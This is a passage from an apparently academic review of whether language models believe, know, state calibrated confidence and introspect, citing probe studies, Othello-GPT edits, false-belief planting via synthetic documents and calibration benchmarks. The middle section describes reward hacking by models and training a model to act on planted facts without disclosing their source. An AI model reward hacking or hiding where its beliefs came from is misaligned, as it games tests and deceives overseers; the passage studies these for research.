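The full study tested three models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. The probe was trained on other questions, mostly ones the model could answer. On average, its K was 40% higher than that of the best external method (for example, 0.7 rather than 0.5). The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama.

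For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one, although a model never wrote it in 1,000 attempts. Using the probe to choose among the answers a model wrote raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy would have been 32.0% if those answers had always included the correct one.

A probe can get a perfect K by ranking the right answer above the wrong ones, even if it gives the right answer a low score. In the Volvo example, the probe gave "Volvo Buses" a score of 0.465 and "Volvo" 0.080, so it rated both as more likely wrong than right. Gekhman and colleagues also acknowledge that the study used one wording per question and didn't test related facts.

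### Whether the model knows more than it says

A probe can outperform a model's answers simply because the model always gives the same answer. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked a model with 0.6 billion parameters whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. Half did, and the model said yes every time, so its accuracy was 50%. A probe of its activations separated the conclusions that followed from those that didn't with an AUC of 0.964.

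Most of that information was also in the model's output probabilities. The model always favoured "YES" over "NO", but usually by less when the conclusion was invalid. The size of this preference alone separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.887. The model's threshold for answering "YES" was too low, and changing only that threshold raised accuracy to 81%. In a model with 8 billion parameters, the AUC was 0.989 for the probe and 0.980 for the output probabilities, so the probe could add little.

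A badly placed threshold can't explain the gap that Gekhman and colleagues found, because K depends only on how answers rank. Another result from Villuri and colleagues is more of a challenge to that finding. When models wrote out their own conclusions, a classifier using ten visible features of the text, such as its length, predicted correctness at least as well as the probes did. Short names offer fewer clues of this kind, but a fair test should still check for them. It should also check whether another model's activations would work equally well, since some of what a probe detects may be available to any model that reads the question. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) separates this shared information from information specific to the model.

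If the gap survives these checks, the activations would contain information about which answer is right that the model's outputs don't convey. That alone would meet Gekhman and colleagues' definition of hidden knowledge. The most striking cases, in which a model never writes the right answer in 1,000 attempts, are the least convincing under Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions, because whatever represents that answer as correct seems to have little influence on what the model writes. The representation fails their use condition unless it influences something else the model does.

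Gekhman and colleagues compare their finding to having a word on the tip of your tongue. People in that state usually recognise the word when they hear it, which is a good reason to say they knew it. The equivalent for a model is judging an answer correct when shown it. In every setting of the study, a model's probability of replying "True" to an answer ranked answers better than its probability of writing them. This evidence, which requires no probe, supports the claim that these models recognise more right answers than they produce.

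The claim that models know facts they can neither produce nor recognise rests on probes alone. In these cases only the probe identifies the facts, and it was trained on labels that the model didn't supply. The gap between what a probe can identify and what a model can say therefore doesn't show that the model knows more than it says, unless information that a model contains but doesn't use can count as its knowledge. Many philosophers would reject that premise, because an unopened atlas also contains information without knowing it.

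## What happens when researchers plant or alter a belief

To test whether a model relies on what a probe detects, researchers change something inside the model and see what else changes. A probe score of 0.93 for "Canberra is the capital of Australia" doesn't show that reliance. Researchers can alter the activations while the model is running or change the weights, for example by training the model on documents about an invented fact.

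When researchers plant or alter a belief, they know what they changed and can compare the same model with and without the change. Planting a falsehood also helps with the problem that most true statements are widely accepted. If researchers teach a model that cakes should bake at 450°F, when nearly every recipe gives 350°F, neither truth nor general acceptance can explain why the model recommends 450°F.

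### Information, use and error

Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, sets three conditions for saying that a pattern of activations represents some property:

- the pattern carries information about the property;
- the system uses that information to do its task;
- the pattern could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property.

Carrying information is a matter of reducing uncertainty. *Representation in large language models* uses the standard measure:

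I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

Here H(X) is our average uncertainty about X, and H(X | Y) is the average uncertainty that remains once we know Y. If half the statements in a set are true, our uncertainty about whether a given one is true is 1 bit. Activations can carry from 0 bits of information about whether it is true, if they don't reduce that uncertainty, to 1 bit, if they remove it.

The second condition matters because, by this measure, almost everything carries information about something. A printed map of Toronto carries information about the ink at the factory, but nobody uses that information to find a street.

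The third condition is harder to define. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that in Dretske's strict sense, a state carries the information that something is true only if the state makes it certain. A state that represented only the information it carried in this sense could therefore never be wrong. Looser definitions allow for error, but we still need a standard for what counts as an error.

*Representation in large language models* does not include misrepresentation among its conditions for representation. A driver who stays on the highways does just as well with a map that gets all the other streets wrong, and a driver who holds a perfect map the wrong way round gets lost. These examples are good reasons not to equate error with failure, but they assume that we can tell a correct map from an incorrect one. We need a similar standard for beliefs about capital cities, because those beliefs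 can be false.

### Editing the board in Othello-GPT

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a 64-square grid. Each move must trap some of the opponent's discs in a line, and those discs then change colour. For *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small network called Othello-GPT to continue lists of moves from 20 million random games. The lists contained only the names of squares, such as E6, and nothing about the board or the rules.

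The network's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time. To check that it hadn't memorised the games, the researchers picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without any games that began with it. This copy's error rate on the full range of games was still 0.02%.

The researchers then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the network's activations. The best probes were wrong 1.7% of the time, compared with about 26% for probes of a network with random weights. To test whether the network used this information, the researchers altered the activations until the probe classified one disc as a different colour. They then ran the rest of the network and compared its predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting both the illegal moves it predicted and the legal moves it missed.

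| Altered board | Average errors without the edit | Average errors with the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Could occur in a legal game | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Could not occur in a legal game | 2.59 | 0.06 |

The second row is especially good evidence that the network uses an internal board, because no game in its training data could have led to an impossible position.

Li and colleagues needed a complicated probe to find the board, since simple linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that the linear probes failed because the network tracks which discs belong to the player about to move, not which are black. Linear probes for "mine" and "yours" were up to 99.6% accurate, so a failed probe may mean only that researchers looked for the wrong property. Late in the game,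 the network often computed the legal moves before the whole board, so it probably has a second method for finding them. But editing its representation of the board still changed its predictions, so a system can use a representation without depending on it entirely.

The result doesn't seem to be limited to one small network. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, tested seven language models on Othello, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5, and concluded that they all learn the layout of the board.

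Othello-GPT meets all three of Harding's conditions. An edit can make its internal board wrong about the game, for example by putting a black disc on E6 when the moves so far put a white one there. But the network uses its board only to predict moves. A person who believes there is a black disc on E6 can also count the discs, describe the position to a friend or regret an earlier move. To test for something closer to belief, researchers need a system that can use a fact in many ways.

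### Planting false facts in a language model

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, compared three ways of making a language model believe something false:

- **Prompting:** another model writes 20 persuasive sets of instructions that present the falsehood as fact, and the researchers use the most effective one.
- **Editing weights:** a program called AlphaEdit changes the weights so that a subject, such as the best temperature for baking cakes, leads to a new answer.
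- **Training on synthetic documents:** the model trains on 40,000 invented articles, textbook passages and papers that treat the falsehood as true, mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages.

Researchers planted 24 falsehoods, mostly one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. Some were about events after the model's training data ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group of countries. Others were about earlier events, or were subtle technical errors, such as the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane. The least plausible ones contradicted basic knowledge, such as the claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square.

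The researchers measured three things. **Generality** means that the model uses the falsehood in related tasks. A model that believes cakes bake at 450°F should use that temperature when it writes code for a smart oven, and should allow for the extra wear when it estimates a bakery's maintenance costs. **Robustness** means that the belief survives challenge. To test this, the researchers told the model that it had just been trained on something false, asked it to find the mistakes in a text that repeated the falsehood, and had another model argue with it for four turns. **Internal resemblance** means that a truth probe trained on ordinary facts classifies the planted statement as true and the real fact as false.

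| Method | Generality | Robustness | Internal resemblance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | High | Low | High |
| Editing weights | Low | Low | Low |
| Synthetic documents | High | High | High |

The least plausible falsehoods were an exception, even with synthetic documents. The model that had learned the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems but could identify it as a mistake when asked to criticise a text.

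The prompted model shows why one measure isn't enough. It used the falsehood in its work and passed the probe test, but often abandoned the claim under pressure. Similarly, a model told to pretend did well on direct questions but badly when asked to examine its reasoning. The model trained on documents behaved differently, which suggests that it wasn't pretending. Time to think made little difference. A reasoning model with the false belief about cakes acknowledged that 350°F was common advice but still settled on 450°F.

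Slocum and colleagues also tried a stricter probe. They planted 20 falsehoods and 20 truths in a smaller model and looked for any direction in its activations that separated the falsehoods from true statements. They found one that worked for most of the planted falsehoods. The exceptions were the most plausible falsehoods planted with documents, including all those about events after the training data ended.

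The synthetic documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have detected traces of that, so its result doesn't establish that the model secretly disbelieved the rest. People also remember where they learned some facts and still believe them.

### Tests that planted beliefs fail

A planted belief can influence a model's choices less than the model's answers to direct questions suggest. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained eight models on false documents, then had them play a game called Guess the Capital, in which the correct card depends on the facts. The models gave the planted answer to direct questions at least 95.8% of the time, but they chose the planted card only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than models trained on matching true documents. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the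 first is a rate and the second is an increase, but a researcher who had only asked questions would have expected a much larger effect on the game.

The kind of training may partly explain why Slocum and colleagues, by contrast, found that planted beliefs did affect related tasks. In their experiments, training on more varied documents barely changed the answers to direct questions but greatly improved performance on tests of generality.

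Beliefs should also affect what a system learns next. Jose and Stastny (2026) tested this in *Shallow Beliefs* with reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in a test to get a high score without doing the task. A model that learns to reward hack can start to misbehave in other ways. Telling the model during training that reward hacking is acceptable can prevent this wider misbehaviour, so Jose and Stastny tried planting that idea beforehand with about 56,000 documents.

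The model appeared to adopt the planted belief. It spoke well of reward hacking, applied this view in related contexts and held on to it in debates. Yet after learning to reward hack, it scored higher for misalignment (0.37 to 0.55) than models without the documents (0.25 to 0.36). The instruction given during training, by contrast, prevented the wider misbehaviour.

The model may never have really believed that reward hacking was acceptable. A student who thinks a shortcut is within the rules has no reason to become dishonest after taking it. But the planted claim was about what is acceptable, and such claims may work differently from plain facts. Documents did steer later learning as intended when they linked reward hacking to ethical views that the model hadn't associated with it before, so the failure may be limited to cases where a new belief has to override an old association.

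Researchers can also make a test of belief unreliable by training a model to pass it. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, wanted a single model that would believe any fact placed in a marked slot in its prompt. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts, with the relevant fact in the slot each time. They tested it on new facts and counted the answers that relied on the fact without mentioning the slot. On simple questions, the share of such answers rose from 9% for the original model to 86% after training on 10,000 facts.

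In a further stage, Sutradhar and Roger rewarded the model for acting on the fact without mentioning its source. This made the method almost as effective as synthetic documents on some tests, though the model's beliefs still held up less well when a user pushed back. But a model that has learned not to mention the slot might still be following an instruction. They acknowledge this, so they also checked the model's internal activity for words such as "false" and "wrong". These were prominent in the original model when the slot contained a falsehood, but not in the trained one. This is evidence that the trained model wasn't silently rejecting the fact, but it doesn't rule out that the model had no view.

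### Playing Darwin and believing Darwin

Role-play is another way to change what a model says. Sturgeon and colleagues found that light training on a historical character's speech barely moved truth probe scores, and they also tried several other methods. One gave the model written instructions describing the character's life, period, manner and limits of knowledge. Another put up to 32 questions and answers about the character's life in the prompt without giving the name. The most extensive method trained the model on answers based on a written account of the character's outlook, and then on descriptions of itself in character.

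| Method | Answers that identified as the character | How in-character its opinions were, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 100% | 59 |
| Training on 300 answers | 98% | 87 |

Training made the performance more convincing than instructions did, but neither method made the model's activations represent the character's false beliefs as true. Both methods did have a smaller effect on the activations. The researchers compared falsehoods that the character would have accepted with falsehoods on the same topics that the character would have rejected. Under both methods, and for all 15 characters, playing the role raised the scores of the accepted falsehoods relative to the rejected ones, although the accepted falsehoods still looked more false than true.

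A comparison experiment makes it less likely that an insensitive probe produced this result. Sturgeon and colleagues also tested models that had become broadly misaligned after training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as harmful medical advice. In these models, probe scores for false claims denying or excusing historical atrocities rose by 0.28, compared with 0.05 for a lightly trained character's beliefs. The misaligned models also defended their falsehoods 56% of the time, four times as often as the lightly trained characters did.

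The researchers list several weaknesses besides the worry that their probes track likelihood instead of truth. They trained the probes on simple facts, but the characters' beliefs were often plausible theories, such as the one about the aether. They also trained the probes on plain text and then used them in conversations. There, probes at a late layer of the Llama model still ranked a true statement above a false one 92% of the time, but probes at some middle layers did no better than chance. The researchers also used the original probe for models given instructions but retrained it for models with new weights, so they compared the effects of instructions and training using different probes.

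The findings also seem to conflict with those of Slocum and colleagues, whose prompts did make a truth probe treat falsehoods as true. The way each team presented statements to the probe probably doesn't explain the conflict, because Sturgeon and colleagues' results stayed similar when they copied the other team's method. A more likely explanation is that Slocum and colleagues' prompts argued for a particular claim, which a model could treat as evidence, while a prompt that describes Darwin gives the model no reason to think he was right about the aether.

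### From planted beliefs to knowledge

A model trained on the false claim that cakes should be baked at 450°F can apply the claim, defend it and represent it much as it represents real facts. But the model doesn't know the claim, because only true beliefs count as knowledge. The tests can therefore help to distinguish belief from mere assertion, but they can't show that a belief is knowledge, since they don't depend on whether the belief is true.

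Planting a truth would not be enough to show knowledge either. Slocum and colleagues planted 20 truths using invented documents, as they did with the falsehoods. Whether a model knows such a truth depends partly on whether an invented document can be a good source, and no test of generality or robustness measures that.

In another experiment, they rewrote the synthetic documents so that the claims came from well-known experts and institutions, from invented ones or from nobody in particular. This made no clear difference to how strongly the model believed the falsehood. It mattered more that the documents were consistent and stated the claim directly. Whether believing what many documents repeat is a reliable way to form beliefs depends on how accurate the documents are, so a reliabilist would want to know how accurate the model's training documents were. However, the synthetic documents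 all agreed with one another, and earlier research suggests that models may favour trustworthy-looking sources when documents conflict.

Planting a belief can also make a model less reliable about other things. In *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B on synthetic documents that mentioned invented companies and products. The model came to treat those as real, as intended, but it also became more credulous about things the documents never mentioned. The probability it gave to Harry Potter being real rose from 1% to 55%, and the probability for the Tyrell Corporation, a company in the film *Blade Runner*, rose from 3% to 53%.

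In a belief test, a model may affirm a planted claim because it now affirms almost anything. Researchers can check for this by also asking about unrelated falsehoods. A reliabilist would give less weight to a true answer from such a model, because the process that produced it would produce many false answers too.

### The network or the character

When a model playing Darwin says that the aether exists, the belief could belong to at least two things. One is the trained network, which can play many characters, and another is the character, which exists only in some conversations. Shanahan and colleagues, who describe chatbots as always playing a role, with no true self underneath, would say that neither literally believes it.

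The steady probe scores under role-play suggest that the network holds the beliefs, rather than the character it plays, since something in the network seems to keep track of what is true whichever character is speaking. Nutter and colleagues provide further evidence. They trained a base model, which had not yet been trained as an assistant, on documents about invented companies and products, then added the resulting change in weights to a finished assistant. This assistant treated the companies and products as real at least as strongly as one trained on the documents directly, with much less damage to its other beliefs. An assistant can evidently take on a belief that was planted before the network learned to play the assistant.

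But the weights alone don't determine every belief. Sutradhar and Roger's model acts as though cakes bake at 450°F when that claim is in the slot, and presumably doesn't when the slot is empty. If there is a belief about cakes at all, it seems to belong to the network together with its prompt. The network by itself has at most a disposition to believe what appears in the slot.

Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that playing a historical figure mostly selects a character the network already contains, while deeper training can change the network's view of the world. They borrow Chalmers's distinction between a model that plays a role and one that has realised it. Their most extensive character training may fall between the two. It made the larger model deny modern truths more often, by 37.5 percentage points over the original model, when people in the character's time would have rejected those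 truths. Lighter training and instructions gave little sign of this effect. Lightly trained models often withdrew a character's false claim when challenged but carried on speaking as the character. Darwin would presumably have defended the aether, so even the character held the belief weakly.

For a fact like the capital of Australia, it may rarely matter whether a researcher is describing the network or the character it plays, because almost any well-informed character will give the same answer. But if the model plays a confused tourist who insists on Sydney, its answers are poor evidence of what the network has learned, and researchers can't rely on a probe to find out what the tourist believes. A researcher who reports that "the model knows that Canberra is the capital" should therefore specify whether this means the network or the character, and test claims about the network under more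 than one role.

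## What a model's statements of belief and confidence show

The easiest way to find out what someone believes is to ask them. Models readily answer such questions, and we got the 99% confidence figure for "Canberra" by asking our imaginary model.

### Three things a speaker can say

Suppose a friend says one of these sentences:

- "Canberra is the capital of Australia."
- "I believe that Canberra is the capital of Australia."
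- "I am 90% sure that Canberra is the capital of Australia."

The first sentence is about Australia. It is some evidence that Canberra is the capital and that your friend believes it is, since people normally believe what they sincerely assert. The second is about your friend, so it could be true even if the capital were Sydney. People often say "I believe" when they have doubts, so it may be weaker evidence about Australia than the plain assertion. The third gives a degree of belief, which we can compare with how often your friend is right. It also commits your friend to giving all other cities combined only a 10% chance.

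A model could produce each of these sentences without having the belief or confidence it expresses. In pretraining, it can learn that people write that Canberra is the capital, and when they write "I believe" or "I'm 90% sure". If the people who rank its responses during posttraining prefer confident ones, it will learn to sound confident. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that most tests also encourage guessing, because they give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so guessing never lowers a model's score.

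In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) argue that models' reports of confidence may not be evidence of confidence in the way people's are, because models learn to mimic human language. The reports may still be true. A parrot taught to say "I'm hungry" may be hungry when it says so, but we need some other way to tell.

### Moore's paradox

The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that it is absurd to say "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is". Both halves could be true at once, since it often rains without our knowing. Asserting them together is absurd because asserting that it is raining implies that you believe it.

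Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested whether models recognise this. They used Claude Haiku 5.5 and 11 models with public weights, from the Qwen3.5, K2-Horizon and Gemma 4 families. To each of 200 propositions, such as "The side gate is closed", they added one of three endings: "but that's okay", "but I don't believe that" or "but it isn't". They told the model that someone had sincerely made the statement, and asked whether it made sense. Overall, the models accepted "but that's okay" most often, Moore's kind of sentence ("but I don't believe that") less often, and the contradiction least often. People rank them in the same order.

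Rewording the sentences generally didn't make them more acceptable to the models, so the models hadn't just memorised a form of words. Changing the situation sometimes did. In one version, a teacher asks Robin to read a sentence from a worksheet and comment on it. Robin reads "The side gate is closed" and adds "but I don't believe that", which makes sense because reading aloud isn't asserting. This situation raised acceptance by 53 percentage points when the models could reason first and by 40 when they couldn't. Acceptance changed much less for "It's my turn, but I don't believe that", which Robin wasn't reading from the worksheet.

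The researchers then tested whether the models reach these judgements by thinking about what Robin believes. Each model rated how likely Robin was to say various sentences in 12 situations. Separately, it rated how likely each situation was, given what Robin had said. The two sets of ratings should be related as follows:

P(situation | sentence) ∝ P(situation) × P(sentence | situation)

If Robin would never say a sentence in some situation, hearing her say it should rule that situation out. Most models broke this rule. In one situation, Robin has seen the gate is closed, but a feeling makes her believe it isn't. Most models judged that she would say the gate isn't closed, and that she wouldn't say Moore's kind of sentence. Yet when given that sentence, they treated this situation as a possible explanation for it.

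Such mismatches were more common when the models reasoned first. In their written reasoning, the models often named Moore's paradox or stated the rule that sincere assertion implies belief, but they never worked out what Robin could assert from her evidence and beliefs. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models have learned a fact about sentences but not a requirement on speakers. That conclusion may be too strong, since written reasoning doesn't always show how a model reached its answer. The researchers also didn't ask people the questions about the 12 situations, and people might be inconsistent too.

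The study also tests how models interpret Robin's assertions, not whether the models' own assertions express beliefs. A linguist can understand Moore's paradox perfectly and still lie, and a child can sincerely say that it is raining without ever having thought about the paradox. The results are good evidence that models have learned how assertion and belief are connected in people, but they don't show that a model believes Canberra is the capital of Australia when it says so.

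### What calibration measures

Statements such as "I am 90% sure" are easier to check, because researchers can count how often the answers are right. A model is calibrated if the following holds for every level of confidence c:

P(the answer is right | the stated confidence is c) = c

Suppose a model gives 100 answers with 90% confidence, and 72 of them are right. A calibrated model would have got about 90 right, so this one is overconfident by 18 percentage points. Suppose it also gives 100 answers with 60% confidence and gets 66 right, which makes it underconfident by 6 points. The expected calibration error is the average size of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers at each level:

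(100/200) × |0.72 − 0.90| + (100/200) × |0.66 − 0.60| = 0.12

Another common measure, the Brier score, is the average of (c − y)², where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. The 100 answers at 90% confidence have a Brier score of 0.234. If the model had said 72% each time, its score would have been 0.202.

It would then also have been perfectly calibrated, but its confidence wouldn't have helped identify which 72 answers were right. Calibration is a property of a group of answers, so it can't establish that the model knows any one of them. This is true even when confidence is high. Suppose the model with the false rule about national universities gets 90 of 100 capitals right, including Canberra, and says it is 90% sure each time. It is perfectly calibrated, but most philosophers would deny that it knows the capital of Australia.

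Poor calibration doesn't show a lack of knowledge either. A modest expert might say "60%" about everything and be right nearly every time.

A reliabilist could still use the figure of 72 out of 100, because it estimates how often the model's answers are correct when its stated confidence is 90%. But applying the figure to the answer "Canberra" raises the generality problem again, since the model may be much more accurate on capitals than on medicine.

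### Calibration from 2022 to 2026

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, studied models from the AI company Anthropic with up to 52 billion parameters. The researchers mostly measured confidence by the probabilities a model assigned to possible replies, rather than asking it to state a number. The largest models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options, but replacing one option with "none of the above" made them less so. The researchers also had models propose an answer and then judge whether it was true. The probability a model assigned to "True" helped separate right answers from wrong ones.

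Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict, before answering a question, whether they would get it right. Models trained to do this on trivia could partly do it for mathematics and code, but their predictions on those subjects were poorly calibrated. The researchers point out that such a model might be learning how hard questions are in general instead of what it knows itself. Models trained on people's preferences also looked miscalibrated at first, but changing one setting largely corrected this on several tests.

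Developers now rarely publish calibration results. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found none in the public reports for nine models or model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Recent figures come mostly from outside researchers and vary widely.

ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google 200 multiple-choice questions. Some were nearly impossible to answer, such as one about the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, at 0.103. A human volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question, scored 0.105. Guessing at random and stating 25% confidence would score 0.1875, and five of the models did worse than that. The Brier score also depends on how many answers are right, so these differences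 aren't only about calibration.

In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence and was right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated on the standard questions and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports calibration errors on proof tasks of 0.12 for GPT-5.2 and 0.27 for Gemini 3. But GPT-5.2's error was only 0.008 when it gave its highest level of confidence, so those claims were its most trustworthy.

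The gap was much larger on research problems. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) gave ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis. On average, the model put its chance of success at 61.7%, but it succeeded only 10.3% of the time. Its Brier score was 0.351 (lower is better), whereas giving 10.3% every time would have scored about 0.092. Still, it tended to give higher probabilities to the problems it went on to solve, so its confidence was some guide to which problems to try first.

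Training may contribute to overconfidence. According to *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026), calibration gets worse when the reward in training depends only on whether an answer is right. A lucky guess then gets the same reward as a well-founded answer.

### Three ways to measure confidence

Philosophers call a degree of confidence a credence. Keeling and Street think models plausibly have credences, but doubt that the usual methods measure them.

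Researchers can ask a model how confident it is in a claim. The software chooses each token partly by chance, so the answer might be "95%" on one run and "80%" on another. Keeling and Street conclude that a single report can't be a direct reading of a model's degree of belief. But people's reports vary too, and Keeling and Street accept that those reports may cluster around what a person really thinks. Researchers can therefore ask a model many times and average the answers.

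Averaging doesn't help if the model is only imitating how people talk about confidence. It is more useful to check whether the stated number is connected to the model's other behaviour. Smolin and Wilder, for example, found that the probabilities capable models stated were connected to the bets those models accepted. This would be surprising if "90% sure" were just a phrase, but it doesn't show that the models read the number from an internal state. Testing that requires other experiments.

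A second method is to ask the original question many times and count the answers. If the model says "Canberra" 95 times out of 100, its credence is supposedly about 95%. However, the count depends on a setting called temperature. If "Canberra" and "Sydney" are the only possible answers, the probability of "Canberra" is:

e^(a/T) / (e^(a/T) + e^(b/T))

Here a and b are the network's scores for the two answers, and T is the temperature. With scores of 3 and 1, the probability is 0.88 at a temperature of 1, 0.98 at 0.5 and 0.73 at 2. Users can change the temperature without changing anything the model has learned, so these three probabilities can't all be its credence. Users can also stop the software from choosing unlikely tokens, which makes the answers more consistent.

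Keeling and Street concede that a natural choice is to use the temperature from training, typically 1, and leave every token available, but they see no explanation of why the counts should then match a credence. Varied answers also don't always mean doubt. Someone asked to name any Australian city may give a different one each time without being unsure of anything.

But a measure can be useful before anyone can explain why it works. People used thermometers long before they understood what heat was. If a model names the same capital for Australia in 95 of 100 answers, and for Kazakhstan in only 40 of 100 at the same settings, that is some evidence that it is more confident about Australia, even if we don't take either number as its credence.

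The third method reads the probabilities that the model assigns to its possible replies. Suppose the question is "Is Canberra the capital of Australia?" and the probabilities are:

| Reply | Probability |
|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.60 |
| Other words meaning yes, such as "sure" | 0.20 |
| "No" and words meaning no | 0.05 |
| "Probably" | 0.10 |
| Anything else | 0.05 |

The simplest bridge principle treats the probability of "Yes", 0.60, as the model's credence. That leaves out other ways of agreeing, which bring the total to 0.80. Some of the probability goes to irrelevant words, so we might divide by the total probability of replies that mean yes or no, 0.85, which gives 0.94. Keeling and Street reject this too, because "probably" also expresses a view about the question. It isn't clear how to combine a 10% chance of saying "probably" with a 60% chance of saying "yes". Rewording the question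 can also change the probabilities.

Lettered options avoid part of this problem, since the model has only one way to choose each answer. If every reasonable formula gives Canberra a much higher number than Sydney, that is evidence that the model favours Canberra, but not that its credence is 0.94 instead of 0.80.

The replies to all three objections share a weakness. To show that a measure of confidence is useful, researchers usually test whether it predicts which answers are right. Such predictions help people decide when to trust a model, but as with truth probes, the measure that best predicts right answers may not best reflect what the model believes.

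### Whether the numbers fit together

Researchers can test stated probabilities for coherence, as they do with probe scores, by checking whether the probabilities given for a claim and its negation add up to 1. Suppose someone gives a 70% chance that it will rain and a 60% chance that it won't. That person should accept 70 cents as a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, and 60 cents for one that pays $1 if it doesn't. Buying both costs $1.30 and returns $1 whether or not it rains.

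In *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs*, Freedman and Toni (2025) tested seven models on claims whose truth is uncertain. They grouped each claim with its negation, a more specific version and a more general one. The models stated a probability for each version five times, and the researchers averaged the answers.

The probabilities of a claim and its negation should add up to 100%, but GPT-4o's totals were off by more than 10 percentage points in 59% of cases. The average across the seven models was 72%. A more specific claim should also get a lower probability than the original, just as rain tomorrow morning is less likely than rain tomorrow. GPT-4o got this right only 66% of the time. Giving both claims the same probability counted as a mistake, which may have made the models look somewhat worse. Asking the models to think step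 by step made little difference on average.

These models are now old, and later results are better. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) tested Qwen3.8-27B on 480 pairs of questions that differed only by the word "not". The two probabilities in each pair should add up to 1, but the model's stated probabilities missed that total by more than 0.1 in 11.9% of pairs. The probabilities it assigned to its first token were much less coherent, with an average error of 0.293, compared with 0.122 for the stated ones. In 196 pairs, the first-token probabilities implied that the model rejected both a statement and its negation. *Beyond Calibration* also mentions a comparison with people in which GPT-5 passed this kind of test almost perfectly.

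The weaker models' failures with negation are hard to excuse on the grounds that people are incoherent too. People's probabilities for three or more competing possibilities often add up to more than 1, but a well-known theory of human judgement predicts that their probabilities for a claim and its negation will add up to about 1.

A model's stated probabilities can be informative even when they are incoherent. If a model gives a 90% chance that Canberra is Australia's capital and a 20% chance that it isn't, at least one number doesn't match its credence, but both suggest that it favours Canberra. The second answer implies an 80% chance for Canberra, so researchers could treat the two answers as a rough range from 80% to 90%, and trust the model less when such a range is wide.

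They could do the same with our imaginary model by asking how likely it is that Canberra is not the capital. The original 99% implies an answer of 1%, so an answer of 20% would be a reason to doubt the 99%.

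## Whether models have access to their own internal states

In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings. The pairs were identical, but the shoppers strongly favoured the one on the far right. When the experimenters asked why, nobody mentioned its position, and nearly everyone denied that position could have mattered. Nisbett and Wilson also found that people who only heard about such experiments suggested much the same reasons as people who took part. They concluded that participants were often applying common ideas about why people do things, as any onlooker could, rather than observing their own minds.

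Psychologists have since become stricter about self-reports. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) gives some of the reasons. People may judge how well they have memorised something by how familiar it feels. Their confidence can match their accuracy merely because both depend on how good the evidence was. Psychologists therefore look for experiments in which someone who monitors their own mind would respond differently from someone who doesn't.

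Language models call for at least as much caution, because their training text is full of people explaining themselves. A model can write a plausible account of how it arrived at "Canberra" whether or not that account matches what happened in the network.

### What access would require

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets four conditions that a model's description of its own state must meet to show introspective awareness.

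| Condition | Requirement | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The description is correct | A model claims to know something it doesn't |
| Grounding | The description would change if the state changed | A model says it is a neural network only because its developers trained it to say so |
| Internality | The state influences the description directly, not through text the model has already written | A model reads its own odd replies and infers that someone has tampered with it |
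| Metacognitive representation | The model represents the state as a state of its own | An altered network completes "I am thinking about" with "love" because the word has become more likely |

Other researchers also require privileged access, the kind you have to your own hunger, which other people must infer from your behaviour. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) proposes a more lenient definition, on which a self-report counts as introspection if it draws on the model's internal activity to give insight into its workings. One supposed example was a model that wrote a sentence and then correctly said whether its temperature setting was high or low. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) found that models judged their own temperature no better than another model's. A model asked to write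 a "crazy" sentence usually reported a high temperature afterwards, regardless of the setting. The researchers propose that introspection must be more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation.

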